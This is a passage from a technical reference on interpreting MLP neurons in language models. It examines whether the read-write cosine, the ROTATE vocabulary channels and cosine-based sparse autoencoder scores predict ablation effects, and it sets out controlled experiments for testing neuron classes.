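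*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, links neurons with high kurtosis to "prediction ensembling", a stage in the later half of the network where the outputs of many components add up to a prediction of the next word. The paper's experiments delete whole layers or swap neighbouring ones. This removes or moves the prediction neurons along with everything else in the layer, so it cannot show what those neurons contribute or whether suppression neurons do the opposite.

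A more direct test is to ablate concept vectors, which are neurons whose output weights match words for a single concept. Hong and colleagues found them in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B in 2025. According to *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, ablating them makes the model worse at producing knowledge about the matching concept. The weights therefore predict which knowledge will suffer, which is much more specific than predicting a rise in average loss.

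Kurtosis alone would not have been enough to find these neurons, though. The median concept vector in Llama-2-7B has a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers, so selecting the top 10% of each layer by kurtosis would miss about half of the concept vectors. It would also select about 1,100 neurons per layer, most of which are presumably not concept vectors.

### ROTATE

A neuron that serves several concepts may have low kurtosis even if each concept matches a few words well. ROTATE, the method from the same paper, separates the concepts without running the model on any text. It starts from a weight vector w and searches for a nearby vector v of the same length whose effect on the vocabulary has high kurtosis, by minimising

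1 − cos(w, v) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of v)

The first two terms keep v close to w, and λ sets how much kurtosis counts. The resulting v is called a "vocabulary channel". The method then masks the tokens that stand out most in that channel, so that the next search finds a different one, and repeats this 50 times. Together, the channels reconstruct the original weight vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

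The channels contain words that a list of the neuron's top tokens would miss. In a sample of 20 gate weights from Gemma-2-2B, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the whole weight vector. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Runs from four different starting points recovered nearly the same channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched ones, which suggests that the search is not inventing structure.

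#### The input side

The researchers took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model wrote sentences to match each gate channel, and the channel passed if those sentences activated the neuron significantly more strongly than neutral sentences did.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels that passed | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
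| Best alternative method | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

In Gemma, more than half of the channels failed. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the random baseline is 17% to 25%, far higher than a 5% significance level would suggest.

The ablation removes one channel from the gate weight instead of removing the neuron. If v has length 1, the gate value becomes

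w · x − (w · v)(v · x)

For each neuron, the researchers collected the 1,000 examples that activated it most in 2 million tokens of text, and assigned each example to the channel it matched best. Removing that channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different one barely changed it.

Some drop was expected because the examples were the ones that matched the channel best. But the formula does not guarantee that one channel accounts for nearly all of the gate value and the others for almost none, so that result reflects how real inputs line up with the weights. The measured outcome is the neuron's own activation, so the result does not show whether the model's predictions depend on the channel.

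#### The output side

All of a neuron's output channels write at the same time, so one can't assign an example to any one of them. The researchers instead replaced a word with the output weight in a prompt that encourages the model to repeat what it is given, and counted how often the generated text contained a channel's top 50 tokens. Removing that channel from the output weight cut the count by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, but with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points, so some channels evidently affect one another a good deal.

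This tests what the model can decode from a weight vector. Output weights are far shorter than token embeddings, so the researchers multiplied the vector by up to 400 to make it readable. The paper does not report a test of whether ablating the channel from the neuron's output weight makes the model less likely to produce the channel's words when the neuron activates on ordinary text.

#### What channels add to a single cosine

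The neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B with components for time and negation seems to strengthen two unrelated concepts, one when its activation is positive and the other when it is negative. A single cosine per neuron does not capture this. On code with comparison operators, the neuron's activation is 2.76 and it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". On "it wasn't until 1817", its activation is −4.53 and it promotes "until", "wait" and "wasn't", because the negative activation reverses its output weight.

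One could therefore compare what a neuron reads and writes separately for each concept. If a neuron strengthened one concept and weakened another, ablating it would lower the scores of some words and raise those of others, and its overall cosine would predict neither change.

ROTATE can only find concepts that correspond to words. It cannot find neurons that regulate confidence, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, because entropy neurons write where the vocabulary has almost no influence. It also worked best in middle and late layers, so it would be less useful for conditional enrichment neurons in early layers, where the stage hypothesis most needs testing.

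### Cosine and inner product in sparse autoencoders

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) also makes a case for cosines, but of a different kind, between an activation and a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. The usual test for whether a direction w is present in an activation x is their inner product, or dot product, which grows with the length of x. If two tokens' activations are at the same angle to w but have lengths of 50 and 500, they have the same cosine with w, but their inner products with w differ by a factor of ten.

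This cosine compares a learned direction with the current activation, so unlike a static weight measure, it changes from token to token and requires running the model. Evidence that this kind of cosine tracks what a model uses does not apply to the read-write cosine.

Naihin and Stambler replaced the inner product with a score proportional to

‖x‖^a · cos(x, w)

and let training choose a. A value of 0 gives the cosine and a value of 1 the inner product. In layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, training settled on 0.26 when all directions shared one value. When each direction had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. The best single direction for detecting a labelled concept was right 81% of the time, against 67% with the inner product.

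They compared the two dictionaries by removing the directions in each that best detect a concept, then dividing the intended change in the model's scores by the unintended change. As they removed more directions, this ratio rose from 8.4 to 21.8 for the cosine dictionary and fell from 5.6 to 1.4 for the standard one. Ablating either dictionary's directions removed the concept about equally well, so the ratios differed mainly because of side effects. The experiment shows that training with a cosine finds directions that can be removed with smaller side effects. Because the two dictionaries contain different directions, it doesn't show that a direction's cosine at a token predicts what removing it there would do.

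The paper also compares the two scores feature by feature. Cosine does better for 62% to 69% of features in the main setting, a modest margin. Among tokens of similar length, the range is 40% to 70%. Much of the advantage therefore comes from differences in length between tokens.

Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens to show that direction matters more than length. Measured by KL divergence, this changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping the lengths. Part of that difference may arise because swapping directions moves the activations farther. Turning a vector of length 100 by 60 degrees moves it by 100, while lengthening it to 110 moves it by only 10. If KL divergence grew with the square of the distance, this tenfold difference in distance would alone give a factor of 100.

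Entropy neurons work by lengthening the stream in one direction only, which turns it towards that direction. Normalisation removes the change in length but keeps the change of angle, so these neurons are consistent with the claim that length doesn't matter. If a neuron scaled the whole stream up evenly just before the final RMSNorm, it would have no effect on the output.

### How specific the predictions were

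| Measure | What the weights predict | What the intervention found |
|---|---|---|
| Long output weight with an even effect on tokens | Mechanism: the neuron acts through the final normalisation | About 80% of the effect in three models, 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma |
| Output weight that matches words for one concept | Content: which knowledge suffers | Ablating concept vectors impaired knowledge of their concepts |
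| ROTATE channels | Content: which inputs open the gate and which words the neuron writes | Supported for the neuron's own activation and for text decoded from its output weight |
| Read-write cosine | Direction: whether the write adds to what the neuron reads, given the gate | Exact just after the layer, but open for the model's predictions |

None of these measures predicted the size of an ablation's effect from the weights alone. The length of the output weight came closest, since weight decay suggests a long weight must be useful, but it failed as a criterion in Llama-3-8B.

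The entropy-neuron test was convincing because the predicted effect ran through a specific part of the network, the normalisation, which experimenters could block. A rise in loss after ablating these neurons could, on its own, have had many explanations, including the unusual length of their output weight vectors. Blocking the normalisation removed most of the entropy neurons' effects in three models and left random neurons' effects almost unchanged, which a difference in vector length would not explain.

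## What an experiment must show to validate the classes

Calling a neuron "strengthening" can simply mean that its input and output weights point in roughly the same direction. It can also imply that removing such neurons does an unusual amount of damage, pushes the model in a particular direction, or takes away a particular ability. An experiment could confirm any one of these three claims and refute the other two. No published paper sets out tests for all three, so the scheme below is this reference's own synthesis.

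| Claim | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The cosine predicts how much damage ablating a neuron does | The cosine adds nothing once layer, write size, firing rate and gradient attribution are known |
| Direction | Ablating strengthening and weakening neurons moves what they read in opposite ways in later layers and at the output, and both effects reverse when the gate is closed | The direction is no better than chance, or the same for both classes |
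| Function | Ablating early strengthening neurons removes related attributes from a subject's representation, and ablating late weakening neurons leaves the prediction less sharp | Matched neurons of the other class, in the same layers, do as much |

Just after the ablated layer the direction claim is true by arithmetic, so a test of it has to start further on.

### Size

Ablating a class can seem to matter because of the neurons' cosines when another property, such as write size, explains most of the effect. Suppose ablating a class of weakening neurons raises the loss by 0.30 nats, while ablating the same number of random neurons from the same layers raises it by 0.05. The class looks six times as important. But suppose ablating a third group, with cosines near zero and the same write sizes as the class, raises the loss by 0.25. Write size then explains 0.20 of the 0.25-nat difference between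 the class and the random neurons, or 80%. The remaining 0.05 nats could come from the cosine or from any other difference between the groups.

Chance could also produce a gap of 0.05, so one matched group isn't enough. If the experimenter draws 20 matched groups, the probability that the class does more damage than all of them by luck is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), which examines how audio-language models judge whether a speaker is cognitively impaired, uses controls like these. For every group of neurons, the experimenters drew 20 random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer. For eight groups with large effects, they drew 20 more, matched within each layer on how often the neurons activate and their average gate activation. A test of the read-write cosine would also need to match write size and draw the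 controls from neurons whose cosine is close to zero.

Even when control neurons are matched to the class one by one, the combined writes of the two groups can differ in length, because writes add as vectors. If 100 neurons each write 1 unit, their sum has a length of about 10 when the directions are unrelated and 100 when they are all the same. The control group's combined write therefore also has to be about as long as that of the class.

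A handful of extreme neurons, like the ones Qin and colleagues found, can still decide a comparison between groups. To see whether this has happened, one can ablate several thousand neurons one at a time, plot the whole distribution of effects for each class, and fit

log(KL) = layer + b₁ log(write size) + b₂ (share of open gates) + b₃ log(attribution) + c · cosine

where KL is the average KL divergence from the intact model and "layer" is a separate constant for each layer. The coefficient c should take separate values for positive and negative cosines, since the claim might hold only for weakening neurons. After fitting the formula to half of the neurons, the researcher checks whether the cosine term improves the predictions for the other half. Single ablations miss neurons that can stand in for each other, so the group comparison is still necessary.

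Attribution here is the average absolute value of a neuron's activation times the gradient of the loss. The LessWrong post *Do we need sparsity afterall* instead multiplies the gradient by the difference in a neuron's activation between two nearly identical prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, this picked out a small set of neurons with a disproportionate influence on the next token, though the author calls the results highly experimental.

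The attribution term is a severe control, perhaps too severe. If the cosine matters because it tends to go with writing in directions the loss is sensitive to, the attribution score already contains its effect, and c will be close to zero. It therefore makes sense to fit the formula both with and without the term. If the cosine helps only when the term is left out, it would be a quick substitute for a gradient, useful to someone who has the weights but no time to run the model. But it would add nothing to what a gradient already gives, and the size claim in its strict form would fail.

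Firing rate also makes c harder to estimate, because weakening neurons tend to have open gates. If the correlation between the cosine and the share of open gates were −0.8 within a layer, estimating c would take about 2.8 times (1/(1 − 0.64)) as many neurons as with no correlation.

The closest published results are for models without a gate. In each layer of their largest model, Oh and colleagues reversed the output weights of the 16 neurons with the most negative m, their measure of how strongly a neuron counteracts what it reads. This raised the loss by 0.20 nats per token more than reversing other neurons with similar activity and size. Reversing the neurons with the largest positive m also raised the loss more than reversing matched neurons. These results support the claim that strong alignment in either direction predicts a larger effect, but not a claim specific to weakening neurons.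 The comparison did not control for gradient attribution.

A stricter comparison gave a much smaller effect. In four-layer models, Oh and colleagues shuffled output weights between neurons, then paired shuffles that disturbed the weights, the layer's output and its response to small changes by about the same amount. The shuffles in each pair differed in how much they damaged the symmetry that comes from neurons writing along directions the layer reads. Those that did more damage to it raised the loss by 0.004 to 0.009 nats more than their partners. The difference was positive in all six training seeds, so the pairing of reading and output weights does affect the loss, but only slightly when the disturbances are equal in size.

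### Direction

Suppose a researcher ablates a single neuron at tokens where its gate is open and its input value is positive, then measures the residual stream along that neuron's input weight several layers later. The measured value should be lower than in the intact model if the neuron is strengthening and higher if it is weakening. At tokens where the gate is closed, the two predictions swap.

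Four group averages are not much evidence, since random signs would match all four predictions one time in 16. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* describes a similar problem in models with only two possible answers, where any group of neurons that shifts the decision looks specific to the answer it favours. Counting how many individual neurons move the stream as predicted is more informative. Among neurons with a cosine near zero, about half should do so, and the share should rise as the cosine gets further from zero. If the share stays near half, the direction claim is wrong.

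The share is unlikely to reach 100%, especially for neurons near the 0.5 threshold. A neuron with a cosine of 0.5 that writes 1 unit puts 0.5 along its input weight and 0.87 at right angles to it. If a fifth of the first part survives to a much later layer, 0.1 is left. Later layers can cancel that by turning only 12% of the second part against the input weight.

In models without a gate, what neurons write seems to keep its direction. Oh and colleagues raised and lowered each neuron's activation by half and recorded how later neurons responded. In the next layer, the responses matched those calculated from the neuron's write alone, with a cosine of 0.99. They weakened with distance but still had the predicted sign twelve layers later. The experiment tested small changes, and the whole write instead of the part along the input weight, but the results are a good sign for the claim.

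In gated models, the experiment has to separate tokens by gate state. In the first layer of OLMo-1B, the weights alone classify only one neuron in 200 as weakening. When Oh and colleagues included the gate and the normalisation, all but one in 200 neurons, on average, counteracted what they read. Ablating these neurons at every token would therefore contradict nearly every prediction from the weights alone. Excluding what the neurons read at tokens with a closed gate made the two results agree in sign for 90% to 92% of neurons in the gated models, so most of the mismatch comes from the gate, as expected from the algebra.

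#### Which words to measure

At the output, the natural outcome to measure is the score of the words that match the neuron's input weight. The score of the correct next token would be misleading, even though the loss depends on it, because a neuron that removes a wrong candidate helps the right one. Oh and colleagues examined 243 neurons in OLMo-1B that on average counteract what they read, chosen from the 16 in each layer with the largest absolute m. Of these, 177 raised the score of the correct next token.

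*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a direction test that succeeded on a narrow behaviour, the choice between singular and plural verbs. Some of the neurons write against the correct form. Replacing the activation of one such neuron with its mean increased the model's preference for the correct form, 3.48 in the intact model, by 2.7% to 7.0%. These neurons were distinguished by the angle between their output weight and the direction that separates singular from plural verbs. Nobody has run the same test on neurons chosen by their read-write cosine.

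Ablating other neurons at the same time can reverse the sign of a neuron's effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, neuron 13033 in layer 27 opposed the correct verdict by about 2.9 in the intact model and by 0.5 when the experimenters intervened on the core neuron at the basic dose. At twice that dose, it supported the verdict by about 3, although its weights had not changed. A direction test should therefore ablate neurons singly or in small groups before ablating whole classes.

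#### Scaling up as well as down

If ablating a neuron lowers a word's score, doubling the neuron's activation should raise that score. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports a similar test on neurons that respond when a "not" changes the answer. The experimenters restored 256 of these neurons to the values they have without the negation. The log-probability of the original answer rose by 4.05 nats and that of the alternative fell by 2.47, a swing of 6.52 nats. Doubling the change that the negation causes in the same neurons produced a swing of 7.20 nats in the opposite direction. Restoring matched random neurons had almost no effect, and restoration worked about as well in a second model, Gemma 3-4B-IT.

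*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) gives a less tidy result. In Gemma 3 4B, switching off nine neurons associated with hallucination lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, but doubling them left it at 49.0%. (Random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as much.)

Accuracy and loss are poor outcome measures for this test because a trained model is already close to the best setting of each neuron. Suppose the loss changes by 0.01t + 0.02t², where t is −1 when the neuron is off and +1 when its activation doubles. Switching the neuron off then raises the loss by 0.01 nats and doubling it raises the loss by 0.03 nats, even if the two changes have exactly opposite effects on the scores of the words the neuron affects. The prediction of opposite effects applies to those scores, not to the loss.

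### Function

The stage hypothesis from 2025 assigns a role to each class, and Gerstner and Schütze planned ablations that would "conclusively show" whether it is right. One can test the claim about early strengthening neurons with the attribute measure that Geva and colleagues introduced in 2023. Roughly, one takes the residual stream in a middle layer at the position of a subject such as "Egypt", finds the words it points towards most strongly, and counts how many are attributes of Egypt. Ablating early strengthening neurons at that position should reduce the count. To test the claim about late weakening neurons, one ablates them and measures whether the entropy of the prediction rises.

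Both comparisons must stay within the same layers. A late neuron can't change a vector the model has already computed, so showing that early strengthening neurons affect attributes more than late weakening neurons do would prove nothing about the classes. The table gives invented numbers for a result that would support the hypothesis, with all groups matched on number of neurons and write size.

| Neurons ablated | Attributes among the top 50 words | Entropy of the prediction (nats) |
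|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.0 |
| Early strengthening | 12 | 2.1 |
| Early weakening | 18 | 2.1 |
| Late strengthening | 20 (cannot change) | 2.1 |
| Late weakening | 20 (cannot change) | 2.5 |

If ablating early weakening neurons also reduced the count to 12, attributes would depend on early MLPs in general, regardless of neuron class.

#### Content, or just a missing signal?

A group of neurons can pass an ablation test without carrying the information the test was meant to find. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes such a group in Qwen3-0.6B, tested on two-choice questions about capital cities. The experimenters picked 12 neurons for their effect under zero ablation. Setting them to zero on new questions lowered the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had no effect. The effects of the individual neurons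 were almost perfectly additive. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on *other* capital questions didn't change the margin, and mean ablation had almost no effect either. The margin depended on these neurons being active in their usual range, and there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular country.

The attribute test therefore needs a resampling version, which would replace the activations of early strengthening neurons at "Egypt" with their activations at "Denmark". If these neurons add the attributes, Egyptian attributes should become rarer and Danish ones should appear. If the number of Egyptian attributes falls only under zero ablation, the claim that these neurons add attributes fails.

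An experiment could also keep only the strengthening neurons and remove the others. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* reports that keeping just ten neurons, six specific ones and four that are always active, and removing the rest of the 86,016 in the same six layers largely preserved the model's choice of "an" before a vowel. If early strengthening neurons do most of the enriching, a model that keeps only these in its early-middle MLPs should retain most of the attributes.

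The test should also cover many kinds of facts, because a result for capitals alone might not hold for languages or occupations. In the negation experiments, on average only 21.5% of the 256 most important neurons for one relation were also among the 256 most important overall.

#### What counts as sharpening

Entropy is an ambiguous measure of sharpness because it can rise for reasons unrelated to clean-up. The two entropy neurons among OLMo-7B's weakening neurons may change entropy just by rescaling the scores. Leaving them out or holding the final normalisation fixed removes this problem. General damage can also raise entropy, because a model that has lost information about the text becomes less certain.

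If late weakening neurons remove attributes that are irrelevant to the next prediction, ablating them should raise the scores of those attributes more than the scores of unrelated words. For example, after "Egypt is a country on the continent of", the stream may contain "Cairo", "pyramids" and "Arabic" as well as "Africa". Ablation should then raise the scores of "Cairo" and "pyramids" more than that of "piano". A rise in entropy without this pattern would count against the hypothesis.

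Weights can predict which function a model loses when neurons are ablated. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their output weights feed into five induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Ablating the top 1,000 neurons removed 19.5% of the benefit the model gets from such repetition. For random groups with the same number of neurons per layer, the figure was 0.1%, and the largest in five tries was 0.9%. Unlike the read-write cosine, this ranking uses the weights of the components that read each neuron's output.

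### Editing the output weight

All of these tests compare different neurons, which will always differ in something that the experimenter failed to match. Changing the cosine of a single neuron avoids this. The output weight of any neuron has one part along the input weight and one part at right angles to it:

w_out = ‖w_out‖ (c u + √(1 − c²) p)

The read-write cosine is c, and the unit vectors u and p are the directions of the input weight and the remainder. If the normalisation has a gain, u should include it. Changing c changes the output weight's cosine but not its length. The neuron stays in the same layer, keeps its reading weights, and activates exactly as before at a given input.

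Changing the cosine c from 0.6 to −0.6 while keeping the remainder p fixed turns a strengthening neuron into a weakening one. It also moves the tip of the output weight by 1.2 times the weight's length, and a change that large might do harm in any direction. A control edit can move the tip just as far but keep c at 0.6, by rotating p through 97 degrees. If both edits do equal damage, the cosine doesn't matter for that neuron. This control is possible only for cosines up to about 0.71 in magnitude, because above that p is too short to move the tip far enough. For a neuron at 0.8, one can change the cosine to 0 instead of −0.8, which is a small enough move for the control to match.

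Setting c to a series of values, such as 0.6, 0.3, 0, −0.3 and −0.6, would also show whether the effect changes gradually. This would test the effect's direction as well as its size, because the scores of the words the neuron reads should fall steadily as c falls when the gate is open, and rise when it is closed.

The experiments by Oh and colleagues come close to this. When they reversed the most strongly opposed neurons, predictions shifted towards common words by 0.52 more in average log-frequency than in the matched comparison, a difference equivalent to the typical predicted word becoming 1.7 times as common. Reversing the most strongly aligned neurons produced no clear shift. The two kinds of neuron had different effects, but reversing a neuron also flips the remainder.

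They also removed only the part of each output weight along the neuron's reading direction. Doing this in a single layer of their largest model raised the loss by 0.004 to 0.59 nats, while removing equally large parts in random directions raised it by at most 0.01. Doing it in all layers at once raised the loss by more than 21 nats. Uniform guessing among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the model was making confident predictions that were nearly all wrong.

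Most of this evidence that the alignment matters comes from a single direction that the neurons in a layer share. Their reading directions all have a small component along it, and together the neurons counteract that component. Removing the whole aligned part raised the loss by about 5 nats, summed over single-layer edits, while removing only what was specific to each neuron raised it by less than 0.4 nats. That smaller increase is still about five times what removing a random part of the same size produces. An editing experiment on gated neurons should therefore leave the shared direction intact. Otherwise, its result will mostly reflect a property of the layer rather than of the classes.

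Removing the aligned part also hurt performance in OLMo-1B, which has gated neurons. The reading direction in that experiment included the gate, so the experiment did not isolate the angle between w_in and w_out.

### Rules to fix in advance

There are at least three definitions of the classes (by sign, by a threshold of 0.5, and against mismatched pairs), four common kinds of ablation and five common outcomes. Combining them gives 60 analyses, and about three would be significant at the 5% level even if the cosine had no effect. Experimenters have to fix the definition, the ablation, the outcome and the smallest effect that would count as support before anyone sees the results.

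Some researchers in this area already fix their analyses before seeing the results. Oh and colleagues finalized their list of matched shuffles before they opened the evaluation text, and ran the comparison on six new training seeds after trying it on three others. Dam and Gopalakrishnan pre-registered the analysis of their small models, including a label for each range of outcomes. They had trained versions whose gates let through between half and twice the normal negative output. Doubling that output raised the damping by about half, which fell in the range they had labelled "partial compensation".

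The experiment should then test a class definition tuned on OLMo-7B and Llama on models from other families, without adjusting the definition. Models with different names may not be independent. For example, Llama-3.2-1B was pruned and distilled from larger Llama 3.1 models.

Experimenters should also run the same tests on models with and without gates. The direction claim implies different results for the two, since a neuron without a gate has no closed state in which its action reverses. If the size claim held only in gated models, the gate would be a more likely explanation than the angle between reading and writing. Comparing GPT-2 with Llama would confound the effect of the gate with every other difference between them. Oh and colleagues trained a gated and an ungated model of about 124 million parameters with the same recipe, and pairs like that would make a fairer comparison.

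### How far published work has got

| Test | Closest published result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Size, against matched neurons | Oh and colleagues: reversing strongly aligned neurons costs more than reversing matched ones | Gated models, control for attribution |
| Direction in later layers | Oh and colleagues: responses keep the predicted sign over twelve layers | Gated models, full ablation |
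| Direction at the output | *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*: ablating opposing neurons widens the preference | Neurons chosen by read-write cosine |
| Reversal with a closed gate | Dam and Gopalakrishnan: closed strengthening neurons damp what they read | Effects of each class on the prediction |
| Scaling up and down | *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*: opposite effects | Neurons chosen by read-write cosine |
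| Attributes of a subject | None known | The whole test |
| Sharpness of the prediction | None known | The whole test |
| Editing the cosine at constant length | Oh and colleagues: reversal of the whole output weight | Edit of the aligned part only, gated models |

*Weakening neurons* may belong in one or more of these rows, depending on its controls.

### Does a description need a causal test?

One might object that these requirements are too strict for a taxonomy, since sorting neurons by their read-write cosine is legitimate even if ablating them shows nothing of interest. Gerstner and Schütze offer their method only as a complement to other ways of analysing neurons. Its advantage is that it covers every neuron, whereas the classification by Gurnee and colleagues covers 1% to 5%. They also warn that similar weights do not always represent similar concepts.

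The objection is right that no ablation could show a cosine of 0.6 to be wrong. A class that failed every test above would still describe the angles correctly and be useful for some purposes, such as comparing models or following a neuron through training.

But the names of the classes imply more than angles. "Enrichment" suggests that a representation gains something, "residual sharpening" that the prediction improves, and "outsize influence" that the model would be worse off without these neurons. These are claims about what happens in a running model, and the 2025 paper treats them as such by calling for ablations. A researcher who wants only to describe the geometry can avoid having to defend these claims by using neutral terms such as "aligned" and "opposed".

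Even a pure description of behaviour can be wrong, as it is for the first layer of OLMo-1B, and running the model on ordinary text is enough to check it.
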